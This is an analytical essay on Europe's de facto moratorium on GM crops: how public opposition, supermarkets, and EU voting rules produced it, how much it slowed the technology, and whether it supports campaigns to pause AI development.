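# The European backlash against GM crops as an analogy for slowing AI

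## The argument from GM crops to AI, and who makes it

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering, which in the 1990s usually meant inserting a gene from another species. North American farmers began planting such crops on a large scale in 1996. The crops met public opposition in Europe, and from the late 1990s to the early 2000s the European Union approved no new ones, although no law required it to stop. This halt is usually called the de facto moratorium. European farmers have planted very little GM seed since.

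Some people who want to slow AI development cite the European backlash against GM crops as evidence that the public can hold back a profitable technology. Others see it as a warning against too much caution, or as a regional delay that mattered less than it seemed because farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops.

### The crops and the precautionary principle

Most of the first GM crops on the market had one of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that would normally kill them, so a farmer can spray the whole field and lose only the weeds. The best-known example is Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which tolerates glyphosate. Insect-resistant plants carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes them produce a protein poisonous to certain pests. Both traits were useful to farmers and seed companies, but shoppers had little reason to notice them.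 Monsanto, an American chemical company that had moved into seeds, led the market, and its main rivals included the European groups that became Syngenta and Aventis.

The precautionary principle allowed European authorities to restrict GM crops when the evidence was uncertain, before anyone had proved harm. In *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, Purnhagen and Wesseler describe it as a general principle of EU law, included in the EU's treaties, and use biotechnology as their example.

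The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes in a discussion of AI, says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious or the measures are cost-effective. A bill in the Hawaii legislature applied the principle to AI and went further still, putting the burden on developers to show that their products are safe. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* attacks that bill as a demand for "trials without errors". Someone can accept the Rio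 version without accepting Hawaii's, so whether Europe was too precautionary about GM crops depends partly on which version is meant.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the analogy runs like this:

1. GM crops were valuable, and powerful companies and governments backed them.
2. Europe sharply restricted them anyway.
3. Public opposition was a main cause of the restrictions.
4. AI is like GM crops in the respects that matter to whether opposition succeeds.
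5. So public opposition could slow AI.

The word "could" in the conclusion can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, the conclusion is only that technological restraint is possible. Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology, or to do so more slowly, despite an incentive to go ahead. On a strong reading, a campaign for an AI pause would probably work. An AI pause is a halt, for a set time or until certain conditions hold, to the development of AI systems above some level of capability. People switch between the two readings quite easily, though the readings need very different support.

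The weak conclusion is aimed at people who think valuable technologies arrive whatever anyone decides. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, takes roughly this position in his book *The Coming Wave*. According to Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Suleyman grants that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and that Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but holds that such efforts all failed in the end and that even slowing down is not an option now. Harrison replies that a technology can be delayed for a long time and still spread eventually, and that a pause might need only a short delay. One good counterexample would seriously weaken a claim as sweeping as Suleyman's, and premises 1 and 2 nearly supply one on their own, so it would hardly matter who had stopped the crops. Suleyman could still answer that the crops spread everywhere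 else.

The strong conclusion requires all four premises to hold, and it also requires evidence of how often campaigns succeed, which a single success can't provide. Harrison looked for technologies where protest might have been influential. This is a sensible way to find precedents, but it is poor for estimating the odds of success because it leaves out campaigns that had no effect.

The American campaigns against GM crops give some idea of what such a sample leaves out. Claire Cummings, an environmental lawyer who took part in them, argues in *The Illusion of Control* that they are a model for responding to AI. She credits them with building public scepticism and giving people an alternative in organic food. But she also says the industry got everything it wanted from the federal rules, so by her account the campaigns did not bring about restrictions like Europe's.

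Premise 4 has no content until someone specifies which respects matter, and Harrison offers a list. It includes the forces driving a technology, such as who develops it, its commercial and strategic value, its makers' lobbying power, and whether ordinary citizens would lose anything by giving it up. It also includes the motives for restraint, chiefly whether people see present or future risks, whether those risks look catastrophic, and whether some event has already demonstrated them. He uses the list to argue that electricity and the printing press, which resemble AI in their breadth of use, are bad guides to whether anyone can restrain AI. Individual tinkerers developed them, whereas a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China.

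### Restraint as an ordinary event

The best-known essay in this debate, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), makes little use of GM crops. Grace wanted people worried about extinction from AI to stop dismissing the idea of slowing it. She argues partly that restraint is common, and lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but where research or uptake appears drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. "Genetic modification of foods" appears briefly in the fourth entry, alongside gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations) and the moratorium that recombinant DNA researchers organised among themselves in the 1970s. Other entries include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering.

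Grace offers the list as a set of guesses. If the GM entry turned out to be wrong, the other entries would still support her point that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces "feebler than commonly thought". She leaves open whether anyone should try to slow AI by any particular route. She also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any delay that cannot last for ever as no delay at all, and she thinks this is a bad habit. This bears on the European case, because on her view a regional or temporary slowdown still matters, and the question is how much.

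AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by a research group that studies the future of AI, is more explicit about how little is settled. Its entry reads "GMOs, in some countries" (GMO stands for genetically modified organism), and it sits in a section of plausible cases that the group has not investigated, with airships and recreational drugs for company. As of October 2023 the group had investigated three cases:

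| Investigated case | The group's estimate of what actors gave up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

There is no such estimate for GM crops, and they may not meet AI Impacts' own criterion. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor gave up substantial value because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. A government that banned a crop to protect wildlife might qualify, but a seed company that withdrew a product because shoppers refused to buy it would not, since it would be responding to its own losses. It is a historical question which of these better describes Europe, and premise 3 depends on much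 the same facts.

Matthijs Maas made the broadest survey of the three and left GM crops out of it. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), written for the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He thinks we undercount such cases because people tend to forget technologies that were never built, or assume in hindsight that they would never have worked. The reasons for stopping varied widely and included cost, infighting and diplomatic bargaining. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure in only "a few cases". He also names features that seem to have helped past restraint, including public aversion, and judges them absent or weaker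 for AI. Maas therefore supports the weak conclusion and doubts the strong one.

### The detailed study

Harrison's other 2023 work, *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, is the one that takes the GM case seriously as history. Harrison published it under the name charlieh943 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It examines whether protests could bring about a unilateral US pause within about five years, and which messages and tactics would work best for protest groups. Harrison chose a unilateral US pause because the United States controls much of the hardware and could act without a treaty, as European governments could on GM crops.

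He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians. He spent about ten more hours on social movements and the lessons for AI, and says he is less sure of that part. He discloses that he had taken part in several AI protests. Most of the research was on premises 1 to 3, but the strong conclusion depends most on premise 4.

Harrison chose GM crops because they combined strong profit incentives with the lack of any "warning shot", an event that demonstrates a technology's potential for large-scale harm, as the Fukushima meltdown did for nuclear power. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, yet the campaigners still got much of what they wanted. He argues that they were helped by trigger events, which are widely reported and quickly turn public attention to an issue, whether or not they are logically relevant to the risk.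 Mad cow disease was one, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. In a later exchange with readers, he said the GM example "might be the best" analogue for AI.

He saw some reasons for optimism: polls already showed public worry about AI, small protests had drawn a lot of coverage, and the biotechnology industry of the 1990s had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying when he wrote. But he gave most weight to one obstacle, which was that the GM protesters had sympathetic parties in government, while advocates of a pause had none in 2023. He left open whether AI would have its own trigger events and whether pressure on companies would work. He concluded that the GM experience suggests a pause is possible but that getting one in the short run would be hard, which accepts the weak conclusion but not the strong one, at least for the politics of 2023.

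In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison also put a number on premise 3, estimating that protests raised the probability of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He estimated 10 to 30 points for Germany's exit from nuclear power, and 5 to 25 for the first national bans on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These are one researcher's judgements, and he says that causation is difficult to show in social science. If the protests made the moratorium practically certain, his estimate still implies a 50 to 70 per cent chance that Europe would have stopped approving GM crops without them.

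### The case as a warning

Several writers draw on the same history for a different purpose. The abstract of Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* describes a technology in terms that fit both GM crops and AI. American public money and mostly American companies produced it, it promised longer lives and less poverty, science fiction had long cast it as the villain, and some commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe. The comparison is weaker on expert opinion, because Grotto writes that most scientists and policy elites consider GM products safe, whereas Harrison points out that many AI researchers are themselves among the protesters.

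In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with genetic engineering as a whole, alongside nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. He focuses on how to govern a technology rather than whether protest can stop it, and suggests that the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks.

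The plainest version of the warning is that Europe was wrong about GM crops. Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019) blames activists and regulators for holding up Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply beta-carotene to people with vitamin A deficiency, and treats the delay as a harm to people caused by precaution. Harrison's readers brought the objection into the AI debate. One of them, Geoffrey Miller, wrote that he was at first uneasy about learning from protesters whose cause he thought mistaken, but then decided that one could study their methods and set aside their goals. Harrison agreed with another reader that Europe had over-regulated GM crops, but added that the concerns about AI seem more legitimate.

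It is fair to separate a campaign's methods from its goals, since a campaign can be effective and mistaken. But doing so limits what the precedent can show. If public pressure can stop a technology that most experts think is safe, then its success is not evidence that the technology is dangerous.

Critics of an AI pause can make their case without GM crops. The *Reason* article on the Hawaii bill never mentions them, and Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* argues from failed prophecies of doom, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s. But the European record is relevant to another of their worries, that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett saw a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite de facto ban on AI development, and elsewhere he suggested that maintaining such a ban would probably take a worldwide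 police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that regulation could stifle one field while the rest of society carries on. Europe managed something like that with GM crops, using ordinary approval procedures and no police state, but only within its own borders.

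## How public opposition became restriction in Europe

Before 1996 few Europeans had a view on GM crops. Those who did were mostly activists and academics, who had been meeting at international conferences since the 1980s to work out a critique of the technology. Their main early success came in 1995, when the European Parliament voted by 240 to 188 to reject a law extending patents on living things (Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). The Parliament passed a modified version two years later. So the campaigners had an organisation and political contacts before the wider public took an interest.

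Shoppers did not seem hostile in the summer of 1996, when the British company Zeneca's tomato paste, labelled "genetically altered", outsold all its competitors. But people had been growing more doubtful about biotechnology in general. In Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, the share who expected it to improve their lives fell from 50 per cent in 1991 to 41 per cent in 1999, while the share who expected it to make things worse rose from 11 to 23 per cent. Part of that decline came before any of the events that people usually blame for it.

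### The trigger events of 1996 and 1997

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably passed to humans and killed several people. That autumn the first American harvest of Roundup Ready soybeans reached European ports, mixed with ordinary soybeans and unlabelled. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

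Only the soybeans had anything to do with GM crops. George Gaskell, a social psychologist who helped run the Eurobarometer surveys on biotechnology, writes in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000) that press coverage of Dolly moved within three days from animal cloning to eugenics and designer babies. He thinks such coverage leaves "residues" that shape how people picture a whole field. But he considers the lack of labels on GM food more important, because people did not want to risk eating it and had no way to avoid it.

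It is less clear how much hostile reporting mattered. An earlier study by Gaskell, which Mohorčich summarises, found that European newspapers greatly increased their coverage of GM food between 1993 and 1996, before attitudes soured, but were not reliably more negative than American ones. Gaskell suggested that the amount of coverage itself turns people against a disputed technology. But his newspaper data stop in 1996, so they can't show whether tone mattered in the fiercer years that followed. In 1998, for instance, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai went on British television with unfinished results suggesting that a GM potato had affected the guts of rats. His institute suspended him. According to The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*, some scientists called him irresponsible, his defenders alleged a cover-up, and many Britons demanded government action.

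### What the surveys measured

The usual evidence for a public backlash is the change in Eurobarometer's figures between 1996 and 1999. The table gives the percentage opposed to GM food among what the researchers called the "decided public".

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | 65 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 |
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 |
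| Denmark | 57 | 65 | 55 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | 60 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | 52 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 35 |

Some accounts give 51 per cent for Britain in 1999, but the survey's own tables give 53.

The decided public includes only about half the sample. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and the researchers counted only people whose answers fit one of three common patterns. Across the EU, opposition within this group rose from 39 to 53 per cent. Among everyone interviewed, Gaskell reports that opposition rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while support fell from 32 to 21 per cent. These figures suggest that the main change in the late 1990s was a sharp fall in support rather than a mass move to opposition.

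The first survey took place in the autumn of 1996, months after the BSE announcement, so the later rise can't be an immediate reaction to the announcement. The second took place at the end of 1999, after European governments had frozen approvals. By then people were responding partly to what supermarkets and ministers had already done.

### The supermarkets

In 1998 the small British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand food. By 1999 nearly every large food retailer and manufacturer in western Europe had made a similar promise.

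*Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, gives the fullest explanation and is Mohorčich's main source. After twenty years of mergers, a few large chains dominated European food retailing, and they competed fiercely over quality. Campaigners who frightened one chain away from GM food could therefore expect the others to follow. The chains were also big enough to dictate terms to their suppliers, who could still buy non-GM ingredients. The pressure moved up the supply chain until farmers outside Europe were avoiding GM seed for fear of losing European customers.

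On this account, the campaigners needed only to credibly threaten a supermarket's reputation, which is much easier than angering a majority of voters. Gaskell likewise thinks the British chains that followed Iceland acted mainly to protect their competitive position and much less because of safety. But shoppers took the withdrawals as proof of danger. One of his focus groups told him, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." So public opinion and corporate decisions reinforced each other, and we can't tell from the survey figures alone which changed first.

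Protesters also disrupted or destroyed field trials of GM crops in Britain, France, Germany and several other countries, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s (Van Dyck, Kenis and Stirling, *The genetically modified organism shall not be refused?*, 2021).

### National bans and the blocking minority

Supermarkets could keep GM ingredients off their shelves, but only governments could stop approvals. The Council of the European Communities had set the rules in *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), six years before the backlash. A company applied to one national authority. If that authority was satisfied, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent the file to all the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If none did, farmers and traders could use the product throughout the Community. If one objected and the authorities could not reach agreement, the decision went to a committee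 of all the governments and, if they disagreed there, to their ministers.

At the objection stage, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave sympathetic authorities, notably in Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, scientific papers and the names of sceptical scientists. The authorities then raised objections and asked for more data. One activist recalled that the companies' applications had been sketchy and easy to criticise. Mohorčich writes that the volume of requests had halted the approval system by 1998. This lobbying may have been the campaigners' most direct contribution to the moratorium.

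National bans depended on the directive's safeguard clause. A government could not normally forbid a product that the EU had approved, but the clause allowed it to do so provisionally if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. In Hansard (1999), British ministers described the clause as a power to take emergency action on "new evidence of risk". Austria used it in February 1997 against an insect-resistant maize, and according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, the EU did not challenge the ban. Five other states followed over the next few years.

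The evidence behind these bans was thin, and in practice the clause worked as a political opt-out. The EU's own scientific committee found nothing new to justify Austria's bans on two types of maize, yet Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to go to court soon. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that none of the national bans challenged by the United States, Canada and Argentina rested on a proper risk assessment, according to the case summary in USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

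The freeze became public at a meeting of environment ministers on 24 and 25 June 1999. By then the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). At the meeting, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Seven more governments promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would approve no product until it was shown to be harmless. Both texts are in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that the declaration would underline current practice, since there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

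The voting rules let five of the fifteen governments do this. Larger states had more votes, and an approval needed 62 of the 87, so any group with 26 could deny it the required majority. The five had 30 between them. Without France, or without Italy, they would have had only 20. France had supported agricultural biotechnology as recently as 1997 and changed sides amid protests at home. Its reversal is probably the clearest case of public pressure changing a decisive vote.

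Green parties also helped. In June 1999 Green politicians ran the environment ministries in Germany, Finland, and the two states whose votes the group most needed, France and Italy. Environment ministers, rather than ministers for farming or industry, handled the negotiations. Still, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg signed without Greens in government.

Denying an approval a majority did not by itself stop it, because the directive required the Commission to adopt its own proposal if ministers failed to decide within three months. The Commission had done this in January 1997 for the maize that Austria banned weeks later, but by 1999 it had stopped doing so. The whole Commission had resigned that March over allegations of mismanagement and was serving as a caretaker, which probably made it more reluctant to overrule elected governments. In a letter quoted by BioWorld, it insisted that it had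 "a clear legal obligation" to keep processing applications, yet it had put new ones on hold after research suggested that a GM crop might harm a species of butterfly. According to the summary published by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the WTO panel blamed the delays on the five states "and/or" the Commission.

### The regulatory ratchet

The bans and the freeze also gave companies, and the governments that supported them, a reason to accept tougher common rules. The EU's single market was meant to let a product approved once be sold everywhere, but each national ban closed part of that market. Tougher rules could reopen it if they satisfied the strict states, which had little reason to give way because they could block approvals and ban whatever got through. This process, in which the strictest member states pull common rules towards their own level, is called a regulatory ratchet.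 The political scientist Thomas Bernauer gives an explanation of this kind in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003).

The negotiations of June 1999 fit this account fairly well. edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations* reported that EU environment ministers agreed to limit GMO approvals to ten years, require traceability and allow ethical considerations into decisions. Britain, which had opposed a formal halt, defended the new rules partly because their clear timetables would make it easier for industry to invest. France and Italy, which had demanded stricter rules, abstained.

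The EU adopted the revised directive in 2001, but approvals did not resume. Aerni (2019), in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle*, sees this as a sign that precaution had become an excuse for delay. The five states could reply that they were still waiting for the full rules on labelling and traceability. Either way, tougher rules did not restore market access as quickly as the companies had hoped.

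### Rival explanations

The most popular alternative to explaining the opposition by campaigning is that BSE made Europeans distrust regulators. BSE probably made later campaigns more effective without determining where opposition was strongest. The best evidence for its influence is that in 1999 Europeans were roughly neutral about GM crops but firmly against GM food, which suggests that they worried more about what they ate than about the countryside. People in France also remembered the scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, and *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) lists among French objections the suspicion that companies were again risking people's health for money. But BSE was above all a British disaster, and a few months after the BSE announcement only 33 per cent of the decided public in Britain opposed GM food, against 69 per cent in Austria.

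Another explanation is that the crops offered shoppers no benefit. Europeans strongly supported genetic tests and GM medicines, and Gaskell found that they would accept some risk in return for a clear benefit. This helps to explain why so few people defended GM food when it came under attack. But it can't explain why Europe and the United States diverged, because American shoppers gained no more from a herbicide-tolerant soybean than European shoppers did.

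The role of economic self-interest is harder to assess. The agricultural economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argue that restrictions suited European chemical companies, whose pesticides GM crops threatened to replace, and farmers facing American competition. Aerni adds that they also suited retailers, who can use GM-free labels to play on consumers' fears. *Seeds, food and trade wars* calls it "tenuous" to treat the WTO dispute as a direct outcome of public opinion and points to interest groups on both sides, but this claim concerns the trade dispute rather than the original freeze.

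The protectionist explanation has problems. The first maize that Austria banned belonged to Novartis, a Swiss company, and European livestock farmers went on importing GM soybeans for feed. The weaker claim that European farmers had little reason to fight for the crops seems more plausible to me. The New Atlantis points out that herbicide-tolerant plants suit farmers who have stopped ploughing to save their soil, a practice that was common in the dry American interior but rare in most of Europe.

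The timing best supports the institutional explanation. British opposition fell back to 37 per cent by 2002, close to its level in 1996, and Austrian and Danish opposition fell as well, yet the freeze continued. Once a blocking minority existed, restriction no longer depended on keeping the public angry. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) treats GM crops as one of many health and environmental risks on which Europe became stricter than the United States after about 1990. If he is right, Europe would probably have tightened its rules somewhat even if the campaigns against GM crops had been weaker.

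### The same crops in the United States

American activists had opposed genetic engineering since the 1970s, well before most Europeans had heard of it, but the crops still spread in the United States. By 2006, almost 90 per cent of American soybeans, 83 per cent of cotton and 60 per cent of maize were genetically engineered.

Public opinion was part of the difference between Europe and America. In 1995 American support for GM products was as high as 73 per cent, and between 1997 and 1999 the share of consumers who said that engineering for insect resistance would put them off a food rose only from 23 to 27 per cent. These answers may not mean much. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people perceive risk, argues that ordinary Americans eat a great deal of GM food but have no real opinions about it. Many Europeans may also have had no real opinions about it before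 1996.

The order of events also helped the industry in America. Gaskell notes that American regulators had settled their rules, and farmers had planted millions of acres, before the controversy grew. In Europe, the imports arrived while governments were still arguing about the rules. American regulators also generally judged the finished product, whereas the European directive required special scrutiny of anything made by genetic engineering. No American state had a vote on federal approvals.

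American campaigns succeeded in some places. They helped to end sales of a GM potato after restaurant and catering chains told farmers that they feared protests over their french fries. They also helped to keep Roundup Ready wheat off the market, and in 1999 Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay moved away from GM ingredients. In these cases a well-known brand was selling directly to the public, or farmers feared losing their buyers. Campaigns had much less effect on soybeans and maize, most of which went into animal feed or was processed into oils and syrups. This supports Schurman and Munro's emphasis on the supply chain, since on both continents the same tactic worked only where buyers were exposed to public pressure.

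### How much credit protest deserves

Public opposition, including lobbying and boycotts, helped cause Europe's restrictions. Campaigners gave national authorities material for the objections that stalled the approval system, and they made GM ingredients a commercial liability. Opposition rose most in Greece, and Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign, with supermarket boycotts, may have been responsible. France probably would not have changed sides in 1999 without protests.

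It is much less certain how much difference this made to the final outcome. This history is compatible with Harrison's estimate of how much protest raised the chance of a moratorium, but also with much higher or lower figures. Austria and Denmark were wary before the campaigns peaked and would probably have objected to some crops anyway, but nobody can know whether they would have found enough allies to reach 26 votes.

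The campaigners also benefited greatly from circumstances they did not create. BSE, the mergers that left food retailing concentrated, and the companies' decision to ship unlabelled soybeans months after a food scandal all helped them, as did the vote weights that allowed five governments to hold up the other ten. American campaigners with similar arguments had none of these advantages, and mostly managed only to keep particular crops off the market.

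## How much the restrictions slowed GM crops, and at what cost

European opposition could have slowed GM crops in four ways: by keeping them out of European fields, delaying approvals and imports, discouraging research in Europe, and holding back the technology in the rest of the world. The first two concern deployment (putting a technology to use), while the other two also concern development (making it more capable). The restrictions had a very large effect on what European farmers planted and a much weaker one on what Europe imported. Farmers elsewhere kept planting more GM crops.

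### Planting in Europe

In 2024 farmers in the EU planted 70,317 hectares of GM crops, 69,411 in Spain and 906 in Portugal, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) by Anses, the French food safety agency. All of it was MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in April 1998.

For the United States, the market research firm AgbioInvestor gives 75.4 million hectares in AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025), while ISAAA (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes biotech crops, gives 79.9 million. They disagree about the world total too: AgbioInvestor has 209.8 million, and ISAAA has 218.7 million in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*. The EU has roughly 100 million hectares of arable land and the United States a little over 150 million, which gives these approximate shares:

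| | GM area in 2024 (million hectares) | Share of arable land |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.07 | 0.07% |
| United States | 75–80 | about half |
| World | 210–219 | about 15% |

Harrison puts the area of GM crops in 2018 at under 0.1 million hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. The European figure is slightly too low. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, reports 115,246 hectares in Spain and 5,733 in Portugal that year, or about 0.12 million in total. The European total fell below 0.1 million in 2022.

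The gap between 0.07 per cent and a half overstates the effect of the restrictions, because Europe grows a lot of wheat and barley, and seed companies had almost no GM varieties of either. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), an extract from an American government report, gives 102,000 hectares as 1 per cent of the EU's maize, which implies a total of about 10 million hectares. If all of that maize had been GM, it would have covered about a tenth of arable land, which is still more than a hundred times the actual GM area. GM rapeseed, sugar beet and soybeans would have added to that.

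Romania provides the best evidence that the law, rather than a lack of interest, held farmers back. Romanian farmers began growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1999, and by the end of 2006 these made up 80 per cent of the soybean crop. They had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007 (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024, *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*).

Spanish farmers, who could legally plant MON810 throughout, were less enthusiastic. It covered nearly a third of Spain's maize in 2013 but only 16 per cent in 2022, according to Inf'OGM's *Europe transgenic crops never stop dying*. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives several reasons for the decline. Drought reduced maize planting generally, MON810 is worth buying only where the corn borer moth is common, and food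 companies pay more for conventional maize. The seed is also obsolete, and companies have little incentive to keep supplying it. The restrictions partly caused this last problem, since European farmers can't buy the newer GM varieties that replaced MON810 elsewhere.

### Approvals and the law

Sources give different dates for the de facto moratorium. A WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, rejecting the EU's claim that there had never been one (WTO (2006) summarises the ruling). June 1999 is the month of the ministers' declarations, but August 2003 is only when the WTO set up the panel. The United States and Canada had dated the freeze from October 1998, and the European Commission's own later timeline runs from 1998 to 2004. The panel's dates are the best to use for the official finding, but approvals had stopped before June 1999 and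 did not resume until 2004.

The WTO panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. It found that the national bans broke the WTO's requirements on risk assessment and scientific evidence, but it did not find that the moratorium itself did. So the EU lost mainly for being slow, and it could stay strict as long as it reached decisions.

The EU had meanwhile tightened its rules. Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 directive, requires an environmental risk assessment of each GM crop before anyone plants or sells it, and monitoring afterwards. A 2003 regulation created a central procedure for authorising GM food and feed, in which the European Food Safety Authority assesses each product and governments then vote. Another regulation that year requires companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and label them. Food needs a label even if processing has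 removed all detectable modified DNA, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed do not need one.

Under these rules the EU has approved many GM crops for import but almost none for planting. The EU told the WTO that it had authorised 34 products between August 2003 and December 2010 (WTO, 2010), and it was still issuing decisions on GM maize in 2026. The US kept complaining about delays, and the dispute was still on the WTO's agenda in February 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, 2026). The only new crop approved for planting was a potato grown for industrial starch, which the EU approved in 2010 and its maker, BASF, withdrew in 2012. MON810's ten-year authorisation should have ended in 2008, but it remains in force because the company applied for renewal in 2007 and the Commission has never responded, according to Inf'OGM's *Mon810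 maize and teosinte hybridisation still unmonitored*.

A 2015 EU directive allowed governments to ban the cultivation of an approved crop in their own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without the evidence of danger that the old safeguard clause had required. Nineteen member states had all or part of their territory excluded from MON810's authorisation. No new crops followed, although Guerrero thinks Spain supported the change to help new crops get approved, presumably because governments that could ban a crop at home would have less reason to block it for everyone else.

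In July 2018 the Court of Justice extended the 2001 law to a newer technology, gene editing, by ruling that gene-edited plants were legally GMOs. Gene-editing tools, of which CRISPR is the best known, cut DNA at a chosen place and can change a few letters of the genetic code without adding a gene from another species. Plants mutated at random with radiation or chemicals stayed exempt because breeders had long used those methods. The ruling made approval nearly impossible for many edited plants, because a company has to supply a test that identifies its modification, and a small edit can be indistinguishable from a natural mutation.

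### Imports

The labelling rules help to explain why Europeans see so few GM products in shops while European livestock eat them every day. Guerrero reports that most food manufacturers in Spain have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label. But pork from animals given GM feed carries no label, and Spain imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it GM. Practically all the animal feed on the market contains some, and non-GM soybean meal accounts for about 2 per cent of sales.

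The restrictions disrupted the maize trade. American farmers planted varieties that the EU had not yet approved, and shippers could not reliably separate them from approved ones, so American maize exports to Spain collapsed after 1998. Spanish buyers turned to Ukraine, Brazil and other EU countries. American industry groups put the loss at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. The loss hurt exporters but was small relative to the value of American farming, and soybean shipments continued.

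### Research in Europe

Companies and institutes must notify the authorities before they test a GM plant outdoors, so the number of notifications is a rough measure of research close to the market. Notifications in the EU fell by almost four-fifths, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, according to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). By 2007 the number had risen to 111, but 31 of those were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004.

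The United States had 1,141 notifications in 2002, when Europe's were at their lowest. That was about twenty times Europe's number, but the ratio overstates the difference in testing because an American notification covered one year and the average European one nearly four. The opposite trends in the two places are better evidence than the ratio. A survey for the Commission found that two-thirds of large agricultural science companies had cancelled at least one GM project, and respondents' main reasons were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market (GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*). This supports the view that public opposition directly affected development, although the companies had an interest in blaming politics for projects that might have failed anyway.

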